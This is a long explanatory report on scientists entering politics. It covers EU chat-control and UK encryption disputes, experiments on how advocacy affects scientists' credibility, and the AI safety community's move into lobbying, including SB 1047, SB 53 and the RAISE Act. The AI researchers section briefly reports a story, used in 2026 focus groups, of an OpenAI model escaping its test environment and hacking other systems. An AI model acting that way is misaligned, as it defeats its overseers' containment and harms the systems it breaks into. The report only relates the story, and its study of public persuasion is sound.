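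| September 2025 | About 400 from 33 countries, later nearly 500 from 34 | Compulsory scanning of images and links | Small changes to an image defeat detectors; scanning on devices creates a single point of failure |
| December 2026 | 594 by 1 December | Voluntary scanning, with protection for encrypted messages in dispute | Software that matches known images is less precise and secure than first claimed; a few per cent of errors would expose millions of people |

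Two of the scientists, Troncoso and Preneel (2023), describe the first letter and the response from Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible. She said that the law did not impose any particular technology and that scanning would look only for child abuse. They replied that any technology a company chose would either remove end-to-end encryption or search the device. Johansson was right that the text did not impose a technology, but this did not address their argument about the possible designs.

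Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* and heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* cover the 2025 letter. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Since then, the argument has mostly been about voluntary scanning by companies.

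Companies need a legal exemption to scan private messages in Europe, and the previous one expired on 3 April 2026. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), 247 organisations condemned the lapse. In July the EU adopted a temporary regulation that allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

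The permanent law was still unsettled on 5 December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it, but a sixth round of political talks at the end of September failed to settle the rules for scanning private chats, as Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects and with a judge's approval. Rudl later reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) that the member states were apparently considering going around Parliament's negotiators.

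On 1 December a leaked document showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The next talks are due on 8 December. The scientists who signed the latest letter support Parliament's position (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026).

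### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most iCloud backups and photos on users' devices, so Apple cannot read them even with a court order. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators, which reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month and challenged the order in court.

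Foreign politicians could put more pressure on the British government than cryptographers could. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. That October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another that covered only "British users". Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* lists the events up to August 2026, when newspapers reported a new challenge by Apple.

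On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the British government had served Apple with an encryption notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would endanger national security. The judges noted that press reports citing British officials had already revealed it. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

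The government argues that judges can already authorise the search of a home, a parcel or a car, and that elected governments should make such decisions rather than technology companies. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it does not address whether Apple can keep a way in for British police that nobody else can use. Secrecy makes that question hard to examine because outside experts have no British design to test, whereas in 1994 Matt Blaze could test the US government's escrow chip and publish the result. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that new British users still could not turn the protection on in late November.

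### Why child protection is harder to answer

In the wiretapping dispute, cryptographers could say that police had other ways to catch criminals. That reply works less well for child abuse images because sending one is itself a crime and harms the child again. Officials can also cite far more cases than the handful of encrypted wiretaps police once reported. America's national clearing house received about 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023. Many were duplicates or led nowhere, but child-protection groups can cite existing reports and do not have to rely on predictions.

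In *We Are Those Children*, the Phoenix 11, a group of survivors of recorded abuse, responded to the scientists' first letter. They asked why the discussion of privacy was not about people whose abuse strangers still trade online. They also accused the scientists of opposing regulation because criminals would adapt. This accusation was unfair, since the scientists wanted other measures, such as social services and prevention. But cryptographers have no special authority on what prevents abuse, so they were weakest on the question survivors wanted answered.

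Cryptographers also have a less simple technical case against client-side scanning than they had against the Clipper chip. Scanning leaves the encryption intact, so they have to explain why it still undermines the privacy that encryption is meant to protect. Their warning that governments will later search for other things is a political prediction, though a reasonable one.

Their argument about errors is stronger against some kinds of scanning than others. If people send a billion private images a day and a scanner wrongly flags one in 10,000, police or companies would face 100,000 false alarms every day. That is a powerful objection to scanning for new images, where software has to classify what a picture shows. Matching known images is more accurate, and companies already do it on services without end-to-end encryption.

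### When large companies want something else

In the 1990s the software industry wanted to export strong encryption, so its interests largely matched the cryptographers'. In Europe the largest companies have mixed interests. Google, Meta and Microsoft already scan some messages voluntarily, and a permanent exemption would protect them from legal trouble. Still, in its *Joint industry call for protecting encryption in the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (2024), DOT Europe, an industry association whose members include large platforms, asked governments to protect encryption. Smaller firms opposed the proposal more strongly in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Open letter to EU Member States on the proposed CSA Regulation*, and the messaging service Signal said it would leave the EU rather than scan devices.

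The results so far fit this division. Cryptographers and companies both wanted to protect encrypted messages, and the temporary law does so. Cryptographers also opposed the mass scanning of unencrypted messages, but large companies want to continue it, and it remains legal. Company support explains only part of the outcome, because Parliament made protecting encryption a condition of negotiating, and in 2025 the German government ruled out scanning without suspicion after public protests. Votes in Parliament and the Council can partly replace corporate lobbying.

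The scientists depend heavily on allies. Heise described them in 2025 as loosely organised, without even a named initiative. They can gather hundreds of signatures quickly, but civil-liberties groups and journalists do the daily work of following drafts and publishing leaks. Support from a powerful company also has limits. In its fight with Britain, Apple could refuse to build a way into its encryption, but it protected the design by withdrawing the feature from the people the order affected.

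### Do people still believe the cryptographers?

Cryptographers' technical claims have mostly been right. The leaked documents supported the 2007 warning about Dual EC. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The theft supports the argument in *Keys Under Doormats* that access built for police attracts other intruders, although the phone companies' systems were not key escrow.

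Troncoso and Preneel's 2023 statement that reliable detection of new images or grooming would not be feasible "in decades to come" was less careful. AI has improved so quickly since then that nobody could make that forecast confidently now, though criminals would still try to fool better detectors. The scientists who signed the December 2026 letter made the safer claim that they knew of no workable system at the time.

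Officials have kept consulting cryptographers on security, even when rejecting their advice on surveillance. After the Dual EC scandal, NIST asked a panel of outsiders to review how it wrote standards. The panel included Ronald Rivest, who had signed the 1997 report and later signed both of its successors, and Bart Preneel, who later helped lead the European letters. In December 2024 America's cybersecurity agency told senior officials and politicians at risk of hacking to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. British ministers, by contrast, issued an order that outside experts could not examine.

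Specialists on the other side have mostly disputed the cryptographers' conclusions. Levy and Robinson answered the technical objections in detail and proposed ways around them. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the most widely used software for matching abuse images, still favours scanning. But in 2021 the Princeton researchers Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, who had built a system to find such images in encrypted messages, warned publicly that governments could misuse it and said they had found no way to prevent this.

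## Does taking political positions cost scientists their credibility?

Cryptographers kept the respect of most colleagues and many officials while they fought governments over encryption, but they argued mainly about particular policies rather than parties. "Advocacy" can mean urging action in general, backing a specific policy, endorsing a party or candidate, or arguing for one's own funding or freedom. In experiments, scientists usually lose little credibility by urging action or backing a policy. They lose much more by taking a party's side, mostly among supporters of the other party. Hardly anyone has tested what happens when scientists argue for their own funding or freedom.

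These experiments measure something narrower than technical credibility, because participants usually read only a few lines about a scientist and give a rating minutes later.

### Urging action and backing a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The post's versions reflected six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In the mildest, Wilson only reported a finding. In others, he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or recommended either limiting emissions from coal power stations or building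 nuclear ones.

Only the nuclear recommendation made people trust Wilson less, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The coal recommendation was just as specific, so specificity alone can't explain the loss of trust. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or they may have been surprised to hear a climate scientist call for it. A follow-up, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), compared scientists who only gave information with others who proposed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution. Proposing a solution raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one, so which policy a scientist recommends seems to matter more than whether they recommend one.

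Kotcher's study had 1,235 respondents, or about 200 for each level of advocacy, so it could have missed a small loss of trust. It also tested only a single post by a fictional man, on a subject many Americans had already made up their minds about. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings. But he warned scientists not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

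People in most countries tell pollsters that they accept policy advocacy by scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter took neither side on questions of this kind, so roughly half were in favour. Conservative and right-leaning people were less supportive of scientists' involvement in policy.

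The survey can't show how people would react to a real campaign. Its question named no policy, so respondents could imagine one they liked. People may also want politicians to follow science without wanting scientists in politics. In Germany, 56% of respondents said in September 2019 that political decisions about climate change should be based on science, and 81% said the same about the coronavirus in April 2020. Yet *An anchor in troubled times* reports that more people agreed with the statement "It is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" once the pandemic began.

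### Endorsing a party or candidate

The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang tested how news of the endorsement affected 4,260 American adults (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). A randomly chosen half read a summary of Nature's editorial with a screenshot from its website. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups then answered questions about Nature, the candidates and scientists in general. The main analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

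Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That drop was more than twice the gap in trust between Trump and Biden supporters who had read only about the redesign. Their trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and the change in their view of its impartiality was too small to distinguish from zero.

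The loss of trust had some effect on what people chose to read. Zhang offered all participants articles from Nature, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The journal gained little from the endorsement, which did not noticeably change what people on either side thought of Biden or Trump.

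The experiment measured how people react when they learn of an endorsement, but most voters probably never heard of Nature's. The effect was two to three times larger among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely than among those who were sure Nature had made one. A journal or group that people already regard as partisan may therefore lose less trust from its next endorsement, partly because it has already lost some.

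Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's result using Donner's scale of advocacy, which ranks telling people how to vote as riskier than supporting a policy. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Kotcher's study concerned an unknown scientist and Zhang's a famous journal, and political hostility grew in the seven years between them. The nuclear result also fits the scale poorly, since the coal and nuclear posts both recommended a policy.

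A third study, *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), examined individual scientists who show which party they favour. It used real tweets and Twitter biographies to create five kinds of scientist, from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Each of 1,704 Americans saw all five in random order and rated their credibility from 0 to 10. The scientists' field, sex, seniority and university also varied. The table compares the credibility of the other four kinds with that of the politically neutral one.

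| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | About the same | 26% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | About the same | 16% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. The strong Republican's score is still hard to interpret because the tweets differed in content as well as party. Respondents may have rated that scientist lower because of a particular claim, so the table doesn't prove that Republican scientists generally lose more credibility than Democratic ones. The penalties from the opposite party are better evidence, since they appear for all four partisan profiles and grow with the strength of the tweets.

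Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who considered political opinions within their expertise more acceptable than opinions outside it. The public did not seem to make this distinction. Respondents found a scientist no more credible when the field in the scientist's profile matched the subject of the tweet. Scientists can also lose some credibility with part of the public without advocating anything. In a separate test, Republicans rated economists lower for sharing research that clashed with Republican politics, even when the economists gave no sign of their own party.

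### Arguing for one's own funding or freedom

Physicists who wanted less secrecy and biologists who wanted no federal law were partly defending their own work, but none of these experiments tested arguments of that kind. The nearest evidence is a study of the March for Science in April 2017, which was partly a response to President Trump's proposed cuts to research budgets. The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed people before and after the march and found that liberals' opinions of scientists improved while conservatives' worsened. But many marchers were also protesting against Trump, so the study can't separate reactions to the request for money from reactions to the anti-Trump protest.

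Older research on persuasion suggests that people lose credibility when they argue for their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for giving the courts more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. By that reasoning, a scientist who asks Congress to leave their own experiments alone starts at a disadvantage.

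University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn't have to be partisan* (2026) reports research finding that distrust of agencies such as the National Institutes of Health comes mainly from resentment of scientific elites, and that this resentment crosses party lines. If so, scientists who lobby for their own budgets could lose trust on both sides, though the research did not test this directly.

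### Separate organisations for politics

In *Organizing Integrity* (1996), the sociologist Kelly Moore describes how American scientists dealt with the risk that political activity posed to scientific credibility between 1955 and 1975. Moore argues that professional societies drew much of their authority from appearing united and objective, and that political arguments inside them exposed their members' disagreements. Activist scientists therefore founded separate public-interest groups, through which they could speak on politics as scientists while their professional societies stayed neutral.

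The American Physical Society could recruit military scientists for its study of missile defence because it had stayed out of disputes over public issues such as the Vietnam War. In 1968 its members voted down a proposal by Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, to let them pass resolutions on such issues. The next year Schwartz and several colleagues founded the group that became Science for the People, and others founded the Union of Concerned Scientists.

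Some groups tried to stay neutral. In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis set up the Committee for Nuclear Information, which explained the dangers of fallout from nuclear tests but took no position on whether to stop them. The committee resembled what Pielke calls a science arbiter. But neutrality was hard to maintain, because evidence that fallout was reaching children's teeth helped supporters of a test ban.

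The separation of science from politics failed more clearly in other cases. Science for the People thought that a neutral scientific society was in practice supporting the government, so its members disrupted meetings of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Operations Research Society of America also abandoned neutrality, but on the opposite side, when it condemned the testimony of Safeguard's opponents in 1971. Societies found it harder to stay out of arguments about their members' own laboratories than arguments about war, and in 1977 the American Society for Microbiology led the lobbying against Senator Kennedy's bill.

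Separation also works only if the public notices it. In the Nature experiment, the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the knowledge of American scientists generally by 0.13 standard deviations and in their impartiality by 0.16. Scientists who had nothing to do with the editorial lost about a sixth to a quarter as much trust as Nature did. Zhang cautions that people may treat such a famous journal as representative of science, so a little-known campaign group would probably do less harm to other scientists' credibility.

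Founding a separate political group protects the reputations of the scientists who join it less than it protects their scientific society's. Alabrese and colleagues found that people thought less of a scientist's research when they knew the scientist's politics. A physicist who endorses a candidate through a political committee can protect the physics society's reputation, but voters who dislike the endorsement may still distrust the physicist's papers.

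### AI researchers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing trust in AI researchers who sign an open letter or endorse a candidate with trust in those who don't. Surveys do show how much trust AI researchers start with. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses four national surveys of American adults between 2023 and 2025. In February 2025, respondents rated AI scientists' trustworthiness at 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. AI scientists did worst on whether their work avoids unintended consequences.

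Opinions of AI scientists were much less partisan than opinions of other scientists. On a combined score for all the questions in 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. AI researchers therefore have less trust to lose than climate scientists, but more of it is shared across parties. If people react to them as they did to Nature, endorsing one party could create a divide that barely existed in early 2025. However, the survey asked about "AI scientists". Many respondents probably pictured the people who build AI, and might judge someone who warns about it differently.

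Focus groups held in 2026 hint that an incident may persuade people of AI's risks better than warnings from AI executives do. The research firm Engagious had conservatives and liberals turn a dial to show their reactions while they listened to arguments for AI regulation. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Both groups found the risks much more plausible.

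This is weak evidence, because Engagious gave no figures, changed other parts of the script at the same time and was looking for messages that would help the case for regulation. Company heads also have commercial motives that an independent researcher might not have. But the result suggests that describing a specific event can persuade people who don't trust the speaker.

Two other studies tested warnings without varying who gave them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. A Harvard talk in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, did better with people who had chosen to come. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment among 89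 attendees rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Open advocates can therefore persuade a willing audience of newcomers, but the survey did not measure whether attendees trusted the speakers more or less afterwards.

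### Legislators, lasting effects and silence

None of these experiments tested legislators, who are usually the people campaigning scientists most need to convince. A senator's staff can check a scientist's claims, and the Senate can call a witness back, as it did with some of Safeguard's critics. But a senator may refuse to listen to a scientist who funded an opponent, even if the scientist is right. Szilard expected money to make legislators listen, but a survey of voters can't show whether that benefit outweighs the resentment of the candidates who lose.

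Alabrese and colleagues came closest to testing influential people when they showed three short profiles of scientists to 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated a strong Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to publish an article by that scientist. They rated a strong Democrat only 5% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them had a comparable bias against Democrats. A scientist's politics can therefore affect whether the public hears from them.

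The experiments also provide little evidence about effects over years. Zhang measured trust once, shortly after people read the message, and it might have recovered within a week. Repeated endorsements might instead gradually turn a small loss of trust into a settled belief that scientists belong to one party. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people again months later.

Finally, the studies don't measure the effects of staying silent. They compare a partisan scientist with a neutral one who gets just as much attention, whereas a scientist who stays out of politics may have no audience. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where the scientific benefits outweigh the loss of public trust. That is reasonable advice about endorsing candidates, but it is too strict as a general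 rule, because most of the evidence of lost trust concerns parties rather than policies, and because a scientist's warning may prevent harm to people outside science.

Fear of losing credibility may already keep too many scientists quiet. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger credibility penalty than the experiment found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. Silence can do harm even when the technical work is public, as cryptographers learned from Dual EC.

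## How did AI safety researchers come to build political organisations?

For most of two decades, AI safety researchers stayed out of politics. Many believed that political argument damages people's reasoning, and that they had nothing useful to ask of governments yet. They began lobbying in earnest in 2023, and by the end of 2025 California had enacted a law that two of their groups had sponsored.

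### A community that distrusted politics

The AI safety community grew up largely online, first on the blog Overcoming Bias, then on LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that opened in 2009, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of LessWrong's early material. In 2000 he had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He soon decided that such an AI would not automatically be moral, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making AI safe.

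In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to treat political arguments as fights, because losing one could once get them killed. After choosing a side, he wrote, they feel they must support every argument for it, as if arguments were soldiers. He complained that AI researchers illustrated a problem in logic by asking whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, an example he thought could only distract students and make Republicans feel unwelcome.

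He told people to learn to reason on other subjects first, and said he was not asking them to be apolitical. But the title, which was broader than his advice, became a slogan, and by 2012 somebody had written a LessWrong post called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". Avoiding party politics was a sensible rule for a forum where people were learning to think, but it gave them no practice at persuading a government.

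People in the field also had practical objections to political outreach. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) describes the predominant view that only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. On this view, working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so advocates would have had little to ask for, and regulation might restrain careful developers while reckless ones carried on. Freitas-Groff replied that governments could still prepare, and that friendly outreach need not polarise anyone. Although the lack of proposals was a good reason not to push for a law in 2017, organisations take years to become useful, so it was a poor reason not to start building them.

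Five years later, Katja Grace found that people who feared extinction from AI still mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, and she collected their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Some expected other countries to win the race. Others did not want to antagonise AI developers, who were often their friends and whose goodwill might make companies take safety seriously. Grace thought they were applying a double standard, because they had spent about fifteen years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet considered a coordinated delay unrealistic. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, citing the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example. She also warned that she knew only her own part of the community and that people in Washington might think differently.

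Many members feared that if one American party adopted AI safety, the other would reject it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, which gave some support to this fear. Some advocates concluded that the order had turned Republicans, who had been neutral, against AI safety. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, thought Republicans mostly disliked regulation in general and anything Biden had done. He believed advocates should have found sponsors in both parties before asking for anything.

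### The letters and hearings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Millions of people could now try the technology, and they took warnings about it more seriously.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not pause quickly. They also asked for new regulators, monitoring of large computing clusters and liability for harm. The letter lists 31,810 signatures, but no leading company paused. Yudkowsky went further in Time magazine that month, calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. His article was the most-read page on the magazine's website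 for a week.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Martin Hellman, who had defied the National Security Agency over cryptography in 1977, also signed. The company heads could sign easily because the statement did not commit them to anything. It still mattered because politicians could no longer assume that only outsiders feared extinction from AI.

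Senators then invited AI researchers to testify. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as witnesses at a hearing on 25 July, where senators spent much of the time discussing catastrophic risks. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a private forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

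Because of this reception, MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost confidence that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, and they now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One of its researchers disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and could help more by working out safety standards that regulators could apply.

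The community was badly prepared for its new audience, the wider public. It had already put great effort into technical research and outreach to other experts. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a member asked about plans for persuading the public, "Why did this work not start 10 or 15 years ago?"

### Fellows in Congress

The community had started advising government from the inside sooner. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year jobs in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's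 *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, so it had reason to choose a flattering figure, but the figure suggests the programme was building lasting expertise.

The fellowships caused the community's first Washington scandal. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the report, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow, and Senator Richard Blumenthal's had come directly from OpenAI. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

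The first charge doesn't fit Blumenthal's office well, since he was proposing to require licences for AI developers. The second was harder to answer. Outside funding of congressional fellows is legal and common, but a busy office may rely on a free expert without thinking much about the funder's interests.

### California's SB 1047

The community's first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors, the groups that formally promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

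Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to modified versions if the changes cost more than $10 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, and it included plans for a public computing cluster.

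Opponents often described the bill as harsher than it was. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill did not require licences or ban models above a certain size, and downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

A broad coalition supported the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from technology companies and labour organisations, and Wiener's announcement on the California State Senate website included endorsements from Hinton and Bengio. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed it because she thought it would harm academic and open-source work. Politicians could find distinguished scientists on both sides, as they could in the dispute over dangerous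 viruses.

Wiener amended the bill heavily in August, removing a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to regulators. He also removed most of the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. These changes addressed many of the industry's complaints, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic, which had requested several of them, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still wanted Congress to write the rules. Wiener replied that Congress was unlikely to pass anything substantial soon, and that California had already had to act alone on data privacy.

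The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, as recorded in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The 48 included at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Brice (2024) writes in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the veto followed an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

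According to The Hill, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was reasonable, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But Wiener had chosen the $100 million threshold partly to spare small companies, and including their models would have brought more opposition. The objection was an argument for a wider law, but Newsom did not request one and instead asked Li and other experts to advise him on rules for advanced AI. No one can tell how far the lobbying influenced him, though he clearly took the industry's fears about innovation seriously.

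### What passed in 2025

The community kept enough staff and contacts from the losing campaign for SB 1047 to run another one. After the veto, the sponsors promised in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to continue working on AI safety legislation. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action returned the next year to sponsor Wiener's new bill, SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a new group specialising in state AI safety laws, took the place of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

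SB 53 followed the advice of Newsom's experts, who had recommended openness about risks. It required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it did not ban them from releasing a dangerous model. An early version already set the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

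Wiener then made further concessions, which a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their protection, and companies could defend a false statement as a reasonable mistake made in good faith. A new clause preempted local rules on the most advanced models. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, and would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead. That was a significant loss, because a company may use its most capable model for months before the public knows it exists. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

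New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, with help from the Secure AI Project. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

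| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models costing over $100 million to train | Makers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and have audited | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | No |
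| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Heaviest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

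The laws make companies accountable for plans they write themselves. Several large developers had already published such plans voluntarily, so the laws changed their behaviour less than SB 1047 would have. But a company can no longer quietly drop its plan, and officials will hear about some incidents they would otherwise have missed.

Technology companies asked Washington to override state laws like these. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners had opposed it, so AI safety groups can claim only a small share of the credit. The vote also suggests that Green-Lowe was right that Republican hostility to AI rules was weak.

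Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the laws remained valid unless a court or Congress overrode them. Congress had passed no general preemption by the end of 2025.

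### The Center for AI Policy and its funders

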